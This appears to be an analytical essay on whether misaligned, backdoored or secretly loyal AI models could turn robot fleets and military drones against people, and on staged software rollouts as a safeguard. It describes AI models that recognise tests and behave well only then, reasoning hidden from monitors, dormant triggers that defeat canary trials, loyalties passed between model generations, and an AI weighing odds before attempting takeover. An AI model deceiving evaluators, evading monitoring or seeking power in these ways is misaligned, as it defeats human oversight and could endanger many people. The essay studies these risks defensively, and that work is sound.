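Reproducible builds and public logs can reveal malware because it makes the software that machines receive differ from what the developer meant to ship. With a misaligned model, the developer trained it, approved it and signed it with the right key. Every machine has exactly the version it should have, so an investigator who compares hashes will find nothing wrong.

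A poisoned model also passes every signature check if it was poisoned before signing. But investigators may find an intruder's traces on a server, an altered dataset, or an earlier clean copy for comparison. Misalignment involves no intruder, and earlier versions of the model may have the same problem. Tests can reveal some bad behaviour, but a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well only then.

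Being able to read a model's aims from its weights would help, but nobody can do that reliably yet. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more limited methods that help with specific safety problems.

Reading what a model writes is also becoming a less useful way to monitor it. Lindsey explains that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Many robot models write no reasoning at all, so operators have to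 infer what a robot is trying to do almost entirely from its movements.

There is reason to be more optimistic about interpreting neural networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to interpret. But 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also believes people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

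This could help fleets, because the networks that recognise pedestrians and traffic cones are image models too. But testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on the companies' unpublished designs. Knowing what a neuron responds to is also not enough to establish a model's aims. A driving model would need to detect pedestrians whether it aimed to avoid them or to hit them, so the same neuron would be present in either case.

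### What carries over to small models

Many of the models in a fleet are much simpler than Claude. The controller that makes 12 kinds of humanoid walk converts commands and joint readings into movements. It learned through rewards in simulation, and its training included no text about people, companies or tests. Such a model can find an odd way to earn its reward, which might make a robot walk dangerously, but it has no apparent means of forming plans about the world or hiding them. The worrying kind of misalignment probably requires a model that represents far more than its own joints. A small perception model that fails to recognise cones is faulty rather than misaligned, even if the result is serious.

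Poisoning, by contrast, should carry over well, because a model needs neither language nor plans to respond to a trigger. Researchers planted backdoors in small image classifiers as early as 2017. Many kinds of model may also be able to pass on traits to models trained on their outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues used images of random noise to train a small network to imitate outputs of a digit-recognising network that were unrelated to digits. The trained network could then recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits, but only if both networks had started from the same weights.

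Vision-language-action models fall between these extremes. OpenVLA contains a complete language model, and fine-tuning it for a new robot barely changes most of its weights. It might therefore retain some tendencies the language model learned from text. It is unknown whether those tendencies affect how an arm moves, since experiments so far have mostly measured whether robots complete tasks.

In designs like Scout AI's, the risk of misalignment is greatest in the large model that makes the plan, because it has the broadest knowledge and decides where the machines go. According to TechSpot, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it is hard to verify whether such models behave reliably and securely. The smaller models offer limited protection against a bad plan, because they are trained to carry out the commands they receive.

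## Whether one component could turn fleets against people

A planning model that sends a few drones to the wrong truck can do only limited damage. If similar models directed much of an army, or thousands of robots in homes and on streets, an attacker or a misaligned model might use the machines to hurt people on a large scale or even to seize power. Nobody has done this, so the best way to judge the danger is to break it into parts and check each one. For one component to turn fleets against people and keep them that way, five things have to be true:

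- capability: many machines exist that can do serious physical harm
- reach: they share a component that an attacker or a misaligned AI model can get at
- redirection: through that component, the attacker or model can make the machines do something new that serves its aim, instead of only stopping them
- surprise: the machines act together before people respond
- endurance: people can't cut off power, fuel, ammunition or maintenance in time

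A takeover, in which an AI or a small group gains control of a country or the world and nobody can win it back, needs all five. An attack doesn't need endurance to kill many people, because it may be over before anyone can switch the machines off.

### The case for concern

Vermeer and colleagues warn that robots may be one update away from hostile use. They worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They are most concerned about robots that can move freely, have skilful hands and carry enough computing power to run an AGI on board. A hacked humanoid could do much of what a person can, which would make it far more dangerous than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner.

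In the most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Long Beach and Los Angeles. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of American container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who know how to do the work.

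The tanks would burn within hours, so this scenario doesn't require endurance. But somebody would have to make or steal explosives and load them onto the machines, and the police might well notice that before anything explodes.

Vermeer and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need to install code on future robots, because malicious instructions might be enough to subvert the AI that controls them. A signature check on firmware wouldn't stop that. But the researchers expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could contain the risks if people applied them properly. They also note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

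In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026), Khursheed and Turner argue that integrating AI into the military lowers the level of capability an AI needs for a takeover. An AI confined to a data centre would first have to get weapons, perhaps by persuading people to build them, whereas one that already commands armed machines could skip that step. In *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, Morgan S (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI's abilities from the equipment it starts with, and thinks an AI controlling a large robot army would have to do little more than disable its off switch.

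If that is right, testing a model alone can't establish whether it could take over. The same model might be fairly harmless in a chat service and dangerous in a military headquarters. But the thousands of people who charge an army's batteries, deliver its fuel and load its weapons can shut it down by stopping work, so preventing that may be the hardest part of a takeover. Morgan S also guesses that a rogue AI's best route would be to release a new pathogen, which needs no army. Keeping AI out of weapons would therefore leave that route open.

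### Secret loyalties in military AI

None of this requires the AI to be misaligned. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people might use AI to seize a state. One of the main risks it discusses is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the army or government that runs it while working for somebody else. Unlike a backdoor with a fixed trigger, a secretly loyal system would choose its own methods and adapt them to the situation, as a human spy does.

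In their account, the likeliest culprit is an executive at a leading AI company whose AI systems already do most of the research. The executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation passes the loyalty to its successor. Eventually some of these AI systems run or design military robots. The army would inspect what it buys, but its inspectors may have weaker AI than the company, and the loyalty may have entered the models years earlier. Signature checks wouldn't help, because the company would sign the model.

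In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that nobody could easily build a secret loyalty into an AI model yet. Developers could train models to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and a secret loyalty would have taken so much technical work that other staff would probably have noticed. The researchers expect secret loyalties to become easier to build as AI takes over more of the work, although detection methods should improve too.

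Davidson and colleagues also consider an attacker who hacks military AI from outside. If one company's AI designs most of an army's autonomous systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software in many of them, so a few vulnerabilities could expose most of the systems. The attacker could then disable some and seize others. Davidson and colleagues wrote that military systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for this to enable a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the argument to Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills. Better hacking makes it more plausible that an attacker could get into many machines, but the attack would still require an army that relies heavily on autonomous systems.

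The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, because small forces have toppled governments before. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups can win if everyone else stands aside, for instance because they fear bloodshed or don't understand what is happening until it is too late. Soldiers seem unlikely to stand aside for machines that have visibly turned on people by themselves. They are more likely to do so for a head of state with a legal pretext, so a person who misuses military AI looks like the more realistic danger at present.

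### What redirecting requires

One bad file can stop a fleet, as the Jeep and CrowdStrike updates showed. To redirect the fleet, an attacker needs control code that works in each machine, suitable hardware, targets and good timing.

In *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe imagined that someone had reprogrammed every existing machine to attack people. He concluded that most would break down or get stuck, many at the first door. Robots have since become much better at getting through doors, but reprogramming still can't give a machine abilities that its body lacks.

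How much new control code an attacker needs depends on which commands the machine already accepts. A robotaxi accepts destinations and a drone accepts coordinates, so whoever controls the command system can send them to the wrong place without new code. Making a robotaxi hit pedestrians is much harder. The attacker has to remove the software's avoidance of people but leave its steering, lane following and positioning intact, and a car that detects a serious fault will probably pull over. For a mixed fleet, the attacker may have to repeat this work for each model.

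Robot foundation models are making this easier, since one set of weights can already control many bodies. If a plan needs five tasks in a row and each succeeds independently at the 78% rate that Huang and colleagues reached, about 29% of the robots will finish:

0.782⁵ ≈ 0.29

A 29% success rate would be useless for running a factory or a supply line, where every step has to work nearly every time. It may be more than enough for a single attack, because 290 of 1,000 robots would still succeed. Unreliable robots are therefore a much bigger obstacle to a takeover, which would depend on factories and supply lines, than to an attack.

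Targets are also harder to find in a takeover. An attacker who only wants casualties can send machines to any crowded place, but someone who wants to rule has to find the commanders, soldiers and weapons that could resist, and spare the workers and power stations that the new regime needs. Steckler reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that drones still struggle to tell a destroyed vehicle from a working one, or a fighter from a civilian. The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

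Timing is difficult because a large fleet gives people many chances to discover the plan. Suppose each of N machines has a small probability ε per day of revealing it. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody has noticed after T days is

P(still secret) = (1 − ε)^(NT) ≈ e^(−εNT)

The table uses ε = 1 in 5 million, a very rough estimate based on the SolarWinds attack. Up to 18,000 customers had the backdoor for about nine months before one of them found it, which comes to at most 5 million customer-days per discovery.

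| Machines | Still secret after a month | Still secret after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 0.07% |

One discovery is weak evidence, so the estimate could be too high or too low. A hidden aim in a model's weights might leave less to find than a backdoor that contacts a server, but people would see a robot trying out a new behaviour. The chances of discovery also aren't independent across machines if they are all identical copies that stay dormant until a certain date. Still, an attacker with a very large fleet has a reason to attack soon after the bad version arrives.

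### Machines that people hold, load and launch

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who studies AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that AI could seize military power this way. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he considers whether an AI could seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight.

Steckler's main objection for existing weapons is that most military equipment is guarded, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. The US military has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control over the internet and the power grid.

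A technician could unknowingly carry malware like the fake QBase update to detached equipment. But once the malware is there, nobody can send it commands or correct the plan if the situation changes. It has to activate on a fixed date or determine the timing without outside instructions, which makes a coordinated surprise much harder.

An AI may also be able to redirect weapons it can't access, by misleading the people who use them. American forces select targets with the help of a system called Maven. According to Steckler's paper on military AI, Maven's image recognition raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If 100 analysts each worked eight hours a day, they would have less than ten minutes for each target. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the American military struck more than 13,000 targets, or about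 340 a day, so people had more time for each target they struck than the system's capacity suggests.

If a model quietly altered such a list, it could redirect aircraft that have no AI on board. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that people can't meaningfully authorise a strike if they don't understand why it was recommended. But people won't believe every false recommendation. A pilot might believe that a warehouse abroad contains missiles, but probably not that their own parliament does. Such deception could therefore cause terrible strikes without bringing an AI much closer to power.

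Steckler also objects that "AI-enabled" drones mostly use narrow AI for tasks such as recognising a vehicle or holding a course, not the general models that might form aims of their own. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones that carry a small vision model while larger models in the cloud do everything else. A general model can therefore direct a drone without running on it, as in Scout AI's test. But this requires a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine jam those constantly, which is why many drones there trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. An AI trying to control small drones in a war would have to choose between a link the enemy can cut and an onboard computer that may be too weak to run it.

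His best objection is that people have to power, load and launch the machines. Someone has to switch on small drones, and crews put larger ones on catapults. In August 2026, every unmanned system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot, and the country had trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The catapults break after about 20 launches, so an army with 10,000 larger drones would wear out about 500 catapults launching each drone once. To keep such a force fighting, an AI would need thousands of people to cooperate every day.

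People control some weapons only until they launch or activate them. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* mentions radar-guided missiles that find and destroy a radar with no supervision after launch, and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can select and hit incoming missiles by algorithm once an operator turns that mode on. Corrupted software could make these weapons hit the wrong thing, but it couldn't launch the missile or reload the gun, so crews would probably stop using them after the first few disasters.

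Armies are trying to involve fewer people. According to Transformer, the Pentagon has launched a $100 million prize challenge for voice-commanded drone swarms. In January 2026, the chief executive of a Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming "overstated". But even modest success would let a few operators command many more drones, making the operators' software a more valuable target.

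### How quickly armies could change

Steckler expects armies to adopt autonomous weapons slowly. He lists eight barriers: unsolved technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and oversight by commanders. American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the command system for US nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. A programme called Replicator was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds.

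His paper also contains good evidence that armies can move faster. A small American company won the contract for the LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler thinks a total war would quickly remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles and would eventually change military culture. But commanders would still lack parts that only China makes in quantity, and more money might not solve the hardest technical problems. He also expects such a war would push armies toward masses of cheap drones with human pilots rather than full autonomy.

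The slow pace protects against a shared failure partly because many people can delay or refuse an update. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. If every captain can do that, a bad update will reach some ships much later than others, or not at all.

An AI might instead build its own weapons, but it would then have to move a great deal of material. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that takeover scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that can be hacked. He thinks building a machine civilisation would take a long time and that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack unnoticed. The difficulty is real, but he focuses on human extinction within a few years. An AI would need to move far less material to take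 over one country using weapons that country already owns.

Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable. His conclusion rests on their combination, since many unlikely things would all have to happen. In the same way, if each of the five premises had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold with a probability of only

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

The independence matters a great deal here, as it does for diesel generators. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major war in which armies automate in a hurry, and that each premise then has a 90% chance of being true. Without such a war, each has a 40% chance. The overall chance for each premise is still 50%, but the chance that all five hold is now

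0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 13%

These percentages are invented and are not estimates of the real risk, but they illustrate that a common cause can make an unlikely combination four times as likely, even if no single premise becomes more likely on average. War is an obvious common cause because it gives armies reason to buy more autonomous machines, connect them, and cut back testing and oversight all at once. A very capable AI would be another.

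### The premises for four kinds of machine

| | Robotaxis | Factory arms | Humanoid robots | Military drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can kill in collisions and block roads | Dangerous mainly to people beside them | Potentially broad, but still limited | High, many carry explosives |
| Reach | High, one company updates and commands the fleet | Low overall, with many makers and many updates by cable | High within one maker's fleet | Mixed, with many makers but some shared software and parts |
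| Redirection | Easy to send elsewhere, hard to make attack | Possible within the same work, such as bad welds | Possible for tasks the model has learned | Easy to give new coordinates, hard to find the right targets |
| Surprise | Plausible | Plausible with a shared date | Plausible within one fleet | Only for drones that crews have made ready |
| Endurance | Until the batteries run down | Until someone cuts the power | A few hours without help | Usually one flight |

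Robotaxis satisfy the reach premise best. Waymo's 4,488 cars are spread over 13 operating areas, about 345 in each, and a hundred stopped cars caused serious trouble in Wuhan. An attacker with full control could jam several cities in the same hour, and deliberate collisions might kill many people before the company or the police could react. But cars can't guard a building or arrest anyone. They also depend on depots for charging and repairs, so people would regain the streets within a day or so by keeping the cars away from the chargers.

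An attacker would struggle to turn the millions of robot arms in factories against people, because most are bolted to the floor, many stand behind fences, and workers can switch off the power. The attacker could do more harm by making the arms work slightly wrongly. If the arms put weak welds into thousands of cars, nobody would notice until the welds caused harm on the road months later. Factory arms could contribute to a takeover only by making weapons, and people would have to keep delivering the materials.

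Humanoids are a small share of the world's robots today and cannot yet replace people in most work. They matter to the argument because they could remove Steckler's best objection. A robot that can open a door, carry a battery and plug in a cable could also charge other robots and put drones on catapults. If an army or a large company let humanoids do most of this work, and they ran software from the same supplier as the machines they served, people could no longer end an attack by walking away. Nobody has come close to building such a force, but buyers might put one together gradually, for sensible economic reasons, without deciding to give up control.

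Military drones, by contrast, are already lethal, and Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day, but most of them fly only once. They also share less software than you might expect for such a large number of drones, because many workshops build them and soldiers modify them by hand. Some parts are common to many designs, though. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for about $300 per drone. According to a study that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the modules in all of an army's drones failed at once, the army might hit only about a fifth as many targets as it had planned, so an enemy would gain a lot even without redirecting any drones.

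Large drones deserve more attention than small ones. They can carry better sensors and computers, and Steckler thinks capable autonomy is within reach for machines such as the YFQ-44A, an unmanned aircraft meant to fly alongside fighter jets. There will be far fewer of them, they come from a handful of makers, and each can do much more damage than a quadcopter. Ground crews would still have to fuel and arm them.

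### Takeover and harm short of it

| Outcome | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| A stopped fleet blocks a city or leaves an army without drones | Reach, and people who depend on the machines or get stuck behind them |
| Machines kill many people in one attack | Capability, reach, redirection and surprise |
| Attackers use machines to terrorise people for months | Capability, reach, redirection, and new machines or secret access to replace what police find |
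| An AI or a small group takes over a country | All five, and enough people who stand aside |

The stopped fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan were mild versions of the first outcome in the table. The premises for one deadly attack could plausibly hold for robotaxis, though redirection is the most doubtful. A takeover would fail today with all four kinds of machine because people still charge, load and repair them. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Vermeer and colleagues claim that a takeover could succeed with the machines now in use.

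Some of the harms that Vermeer and colleagues describe require only one machine. For example, a person can use a hijacked drone to follow somebody home. With a fleet, criminals can do this to thousands of people at once and demand money from each, at little risk to themselves. A state could use the same access to spy for years while keeping the option of sabotage. These attackers have a strong reason to avoid a spectacular attack, since it would reveal the access they depend on.

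AI-directed weapons also kill people without any hijacking or misalignment. The introduction to Jacobin's interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), argues that talk of doomsday distracts from weapons that AI already helps to direct with minimal human oversight. Steckler wants advocates to concentrate on poorly controlled military AI, partly because officers are more likely to listen and many of the remedies would also reduce the risk of takeover. His advice seems right for testing, oversight and access control. It is less clearly right for slow dangers, such as an army whose robots maintain one another, because each purchase may look harmless to people who only consider the next few years.

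A misaligned model that could take over only with difficulty might not try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI powerful enough to win easily by many different paths. Without that assumption, the AI has something to lose. Let p be its chance of success, G what it would gain by succeeding and L what it would lose by failing, both compared with continuing to behave. An AI that simply weighs these against each other will try if

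pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L)

If an AI would lose as much from a failed attempt as it would gain from a successful one, it needs a better than even chance of success to justify trying. If it would lose only a tenth as much as it could gain, a chance of about 9% is enough. An AI might have that little to lose if it expected its developers to replace it soon anyway. The obstacles that Steckler describes lower the chance of success, so they should deter some attempts as well as defeat others.

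Even a failed attempt to take over can be a disaster. A model that seized a few thousand armed machines and lost them all within two days might kill more people than any of the faults and attacks that have hit fleets so far.

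## Staged rollout

The harm from a bad update depends heavily on how many machines have it by the time somebody notices. In a staged rollout, the operator releases an update to a small part of the fleet first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. For robotaxis, Bhattacharjee and Shi describe roughly this procedure:

1. Engineers check the code for simple errors, replay recorded sensor data through the new software to compare its outputs with the old ones, and run it through millions of simulated situations.
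2. The software runs in shadow mode on real cars. It receives live sensor data and makes decisions, but the old version keeps driving.
3. A small first group of cars switches to the new version. Engineers often call this a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.
4. The operator waits and compares health measures, such as sudden braking and computer restarts, between the updated cars and the rest.
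5. If the updated cars do significantly worse, an automatic monitor halts the rollout or returns them to the old version.
6. Otherwise the release widens to a whole city, and then to several.

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, recommends that a company's own staff use new software before customers do, where practical. It also recommends writing down acceptable error rates in advance, which makes it harder for a rushed team to explain away a bad result. When a model runs on a provider's server, the provider can stage the rollout by sending a small share of requests to the new version first.

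### How many machines, and for how long

Suppose a fault shows itself with probability h per machine-hour. One machine gets through an hour without trouble with probability 1 − h, and n machines get through t hours with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself nt times. So the chance that the trial reveals the fault is

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − h)^(nt)

If an update contains a fault with a failure rate of 0.00001 per machine per hour, each machine would fail about once in 11 years. A one-day trial on 100 machines would reveal the fault only about 2.4% of the time. In a fleet of 10,000, the same fault would cause an average of 2.4 failures a day.

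To reach 95%, set the chance of missing the fault to 0.05 and solve for the machine-hours:

nt = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − h) ≈ 3/h

That is about 300,000 machine-hours, or 1,000 machines for 12.5 days. The table applies the formula to each stage of a hypothetical nine-day schedule for a fleet of 10,000.

| Machines with the update | Wait | Machine-hours | Rarest fault found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
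| 10 | 1 day | 240 | One failure per machine every 3 days |
| 100 | 2 days | 4,800 | One every 2 months |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 72,000 | One every 2.7 years |
| 5,000 | 3 days | 360,000 | One every 14 years |

A small first group helps because people usually need time to understand a failure, and fewer failures occur in the meantime. Waymo took more than five weeks after the first known school-bus violation to decide on a correction. In five weeks, a fault with h = 0.00001 would cause about 84 more failures in a fleet of 10,000, but on average fewer than one in a group of 100. The benefit is far greater for a fault that disables every machine on installation, since this schedule would expose 10 machines to it rather than 10,000. If failures come one at a time and somebody recognises the first one, a small group doesn't reduce the number of failures before discovery, because a large fleet also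 has only one, though it happens sooner.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that a failure is recognisable. Suppose cars normally brake hard once every 100 hours, and an update makes this 10% more frequent. If the operator could tell which events the update caused, 3,000 car-hours would be enough to detect the increase, or three hours for 1,000 cars. Otherwise, the operator needs about 110,000 car-hours, or four and a half days for the same cars, to detect the increase with 95% probability while stopping only 5% of harmless updates. Watching more measures also raises more false alarms. Together, 20 independent measures that each stop 5% of harmless updates would stop about 64% of them.

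The trial hours also have to include the conditions that would expose a fault. Cars on trial during the school holidays meet few school buses, and no ordinary trial would have exposed the A320 computers to the intense solar radiation that Airbus warned about. The first group to get the update may also lack a type of machine. If 2% of the fleet has an unusual sensor and the operator picks 100 cars at random, there is a 13% chance that none of them has it. The operator can avoid this by including cars of every build.

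### What CrowdStrike staged and what it didn't

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. The company had about 29,000 customers in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. It released new versions of Falcon in stages, beginning with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But Falcon also received frequent small files that described new methods of attack. CrowdStrike treated these as configuration data rather than code and sent them to customers without staging, so that Falcon could keep up with attackers.

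CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in its Falcon program since February. The rules for a certain type of file allowed for 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. In all the tests and in the first files that customers received, the 21st field accepted any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing input. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. Falcon read past the end of its list of inputs, and because it runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. A separate checking program had approved the file because it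 was also built to expect 21 inputs.

Several earlier files had gone out without trouble, but they gave no evidence about the field that failed. A staged rollout would very probably have caught the problem, because each computer crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification. If that happened within an hour on 90% of computers, at least one of three test computers would have crashed in that time 99.9% of the time.

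CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a first group and then to wider ones, waiting after each step. Customers can decide when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike also tests every field with specific values and has added a check that stops the program from reading beyond its list of inputs. A file that would trigger such a read should no longer crash a computer, even if it gets through all the stages.

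A fleet operator might test its driving software for weeks but send map changes, server policies or remote commands to every car at once. CISA, the FBI and ACSC want configuration changes to go through the same rollout phases as code. This is harder when an AI model runs on a provider's server, because the operator may not know that the model has been updated.

### Components that wait

Staging fails completely against a component that does nothing until a certain date, place or signal. During the trial h = 0, and so

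P(detected) = 1 − (1 − 0)^(nt) = 0

for any number of machines and hours.

Accidental faults sometimes stay hidden in this way. The counter that GPS satellites use to number weeks returned to zero on April 6, 2019, and some older receivers that had worked for years then gave a date almost 20 years in the past. But nothing makes most accidental faults stay hidden during a trial, whereas an attacker can design a component to do so. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, longer than the schedule in the table above.

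Testers can search for some triggers by setting the clocks of test machines forward a year, or by feeding them false positions that place them in another country. A trigger that waits for a signal is much harder to find. If the signal is a secret 128-bit number, nobody will hit on it by chance, and a trigger hidden in a model's weights could be almost any object or phrase.

A clean trial is therefore much better evidence against faults than against sabotage. Suppose 5% of updates contain a serious fault and the trial would catch 95% of those. A clean trial then reduces the probability of a serious fault from 5% to about 0.26%. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 is compromised, and that nine out of ten attackers delay the sabotage until after the trial. A clean trial then reduces the probability of a compromise only from 0.1% to 0.09%.

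Staging still delays an attacker. A component meant to hit the whole fleet has to stay hidden until the rollout ends, and during those days or weeks an investigator might find it by other means, such as compiling the source code independently and comparing the results.

### Models that recognise a trial

A capable AI model might not need a fixed trigger, because it could work out whether people are testing it, then behave well in the first group to receive the update. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

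For fleets, this mainly concerns the large models that make plans, rather than the small controllers that move a robot's legs.

A model should find the first stage of a rollout harder to recognise than a laboratory test, because the machines are doing real work around people. But operators often treat the first group differently in ways the model could detect. If only that group has a safety driver, extra logging or an easy route, the model could learn to associate good behaviour with those conditions. Operators can avoid this by choosing the group at random and recording the same data from every machine in the fleet.

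If a model can't tell the first group from the rest of the fleet, any tendency to misbehave in the fleet could also show up in the trial, so the detection formula applies again. But the model might wait for something that only a full rollout provides, such as contact with thousands of other copies of itself.

### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting also leaves machines with the problem the update was meant to solve. Bhattacharjee and Shi warn against infrequent, large releases for this reason, and because faults are harder to trace when many things change at once. They recommend many small updates that are easy to test and reverse.

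The conflict is sharpest when attackers already know about a security hole. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, were preparing to fix two flaws. At least one let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Screenshots of an attack tool leaked on October 20, and the developers released the fixes a day early, on October 21 (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*).

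Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before fixes for two critical PHP flaws came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached a set of decoy servers about 16 hours before the fixes, and a second type of attack appeared roughly two hours after them. Attempts became widespread shortly after the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

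Attackers can compare a fixed program with the old one to find the flaw, as CISA, FBI and ACSC point out. The timing of the second type of attack fits that explanation, although the leak had also given attackers hints. This is a weakness of staging, because the first machine to receive a security fix may reveal the hole in all the machines still waiting for it. It matters less for a car fleet than for public software like PHP, because an attacker would first have to get hold of the update.

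In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. A low number of break-ins wouldn't settle the question, because rapid patching may have prevented others.

A simple comparison suggests how long to wait. Let a be the probability per day that attackers take over a machine without the fix, and f the probability that the fix contains a fault that would disable the whole fleet but that a trial of T days would reveal. If a hijacked machine is as bad as a disabled one, the trial is worthwhile when

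f > aT

Suppose f is 1%, and an hour with the first group would reveal the fault, as it probably would have at CrowdStrike. Then waiting the hour is worthwhile unless attackers are taking over more than 24% of unpatched machines per day. If a hijacked machine is ten times as bad as a disabled one, the limit falls to 2.4% per day, but an attack that fast would still be very successful. A 12-day trial would be worthwhile only if attackers took over fewer than 0.08% per day, even if a hijacked machine were no worse than a disabled one. Faults that only a long trial can find also tend to do less damage, because they occur rarely. So for an urgent fix, an operator should normally shorten the stages to hours but not skip them.

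Most website operators couldn't have made such a plan in October. InfoQ reports that they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had been installed. A fleet operator with a reliable inventory and over-the-air updates saves that time and can use some of it to update a first group before the rest.

### Weekly updates in war

Drone developers in a war may revise their software every week because the enemy keeps changing its jamming. A version in a 12.5-day trial would then be replaced before the trial ended. Reaching 300,000 machine-hours with half-hour flights would take 600,000 flights. Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day, and at that rate the flights would take more than two months.

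But an army has little reason to look for such rare faults in drones that fly once. A fault with h = 0.00001 would spoil one half-hour flight in 200,000. A drop in the hit rate from 75% with the old version to 70% with the new one is far more important to detect. Detecting that drop with 95% probability takes about 1,700 flights with each version, again with false alarms for 5% of harmless updates. The total of about 3,400 flights is well under half of one day's flights in Ukraine, so there is time for a trial even with weekly updates.

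Data for comparing the old and new versions of drone software is hard to collect in combat. A drone that explodes or loses its radio link can't send back data on why it missed, and crews under fire may not record which version they flew. Both versions also have to fly on the same days and over the same part of the front, or a change in jamming could look like a software fault. A small trial may also reveal a new technique to the enemy before most units have it. A commander might reasonably accept more risk from a fault to preserve surprise, as long as units keep enough drones on the old version to fall back on.

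### When rollback fails

Staging limits the damage much better if the machines in the first group can return to the old version. A spare partition usually makes this easy, but the rollback fails if the machine can't stay on long enough to complete it. Many of the computers that crashed because of CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed again at every start, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to delete the bad one by hand. By July 29, ten days after the faulty update, the number of Windows computers online with Falcon was back to about 99% of its usual level.

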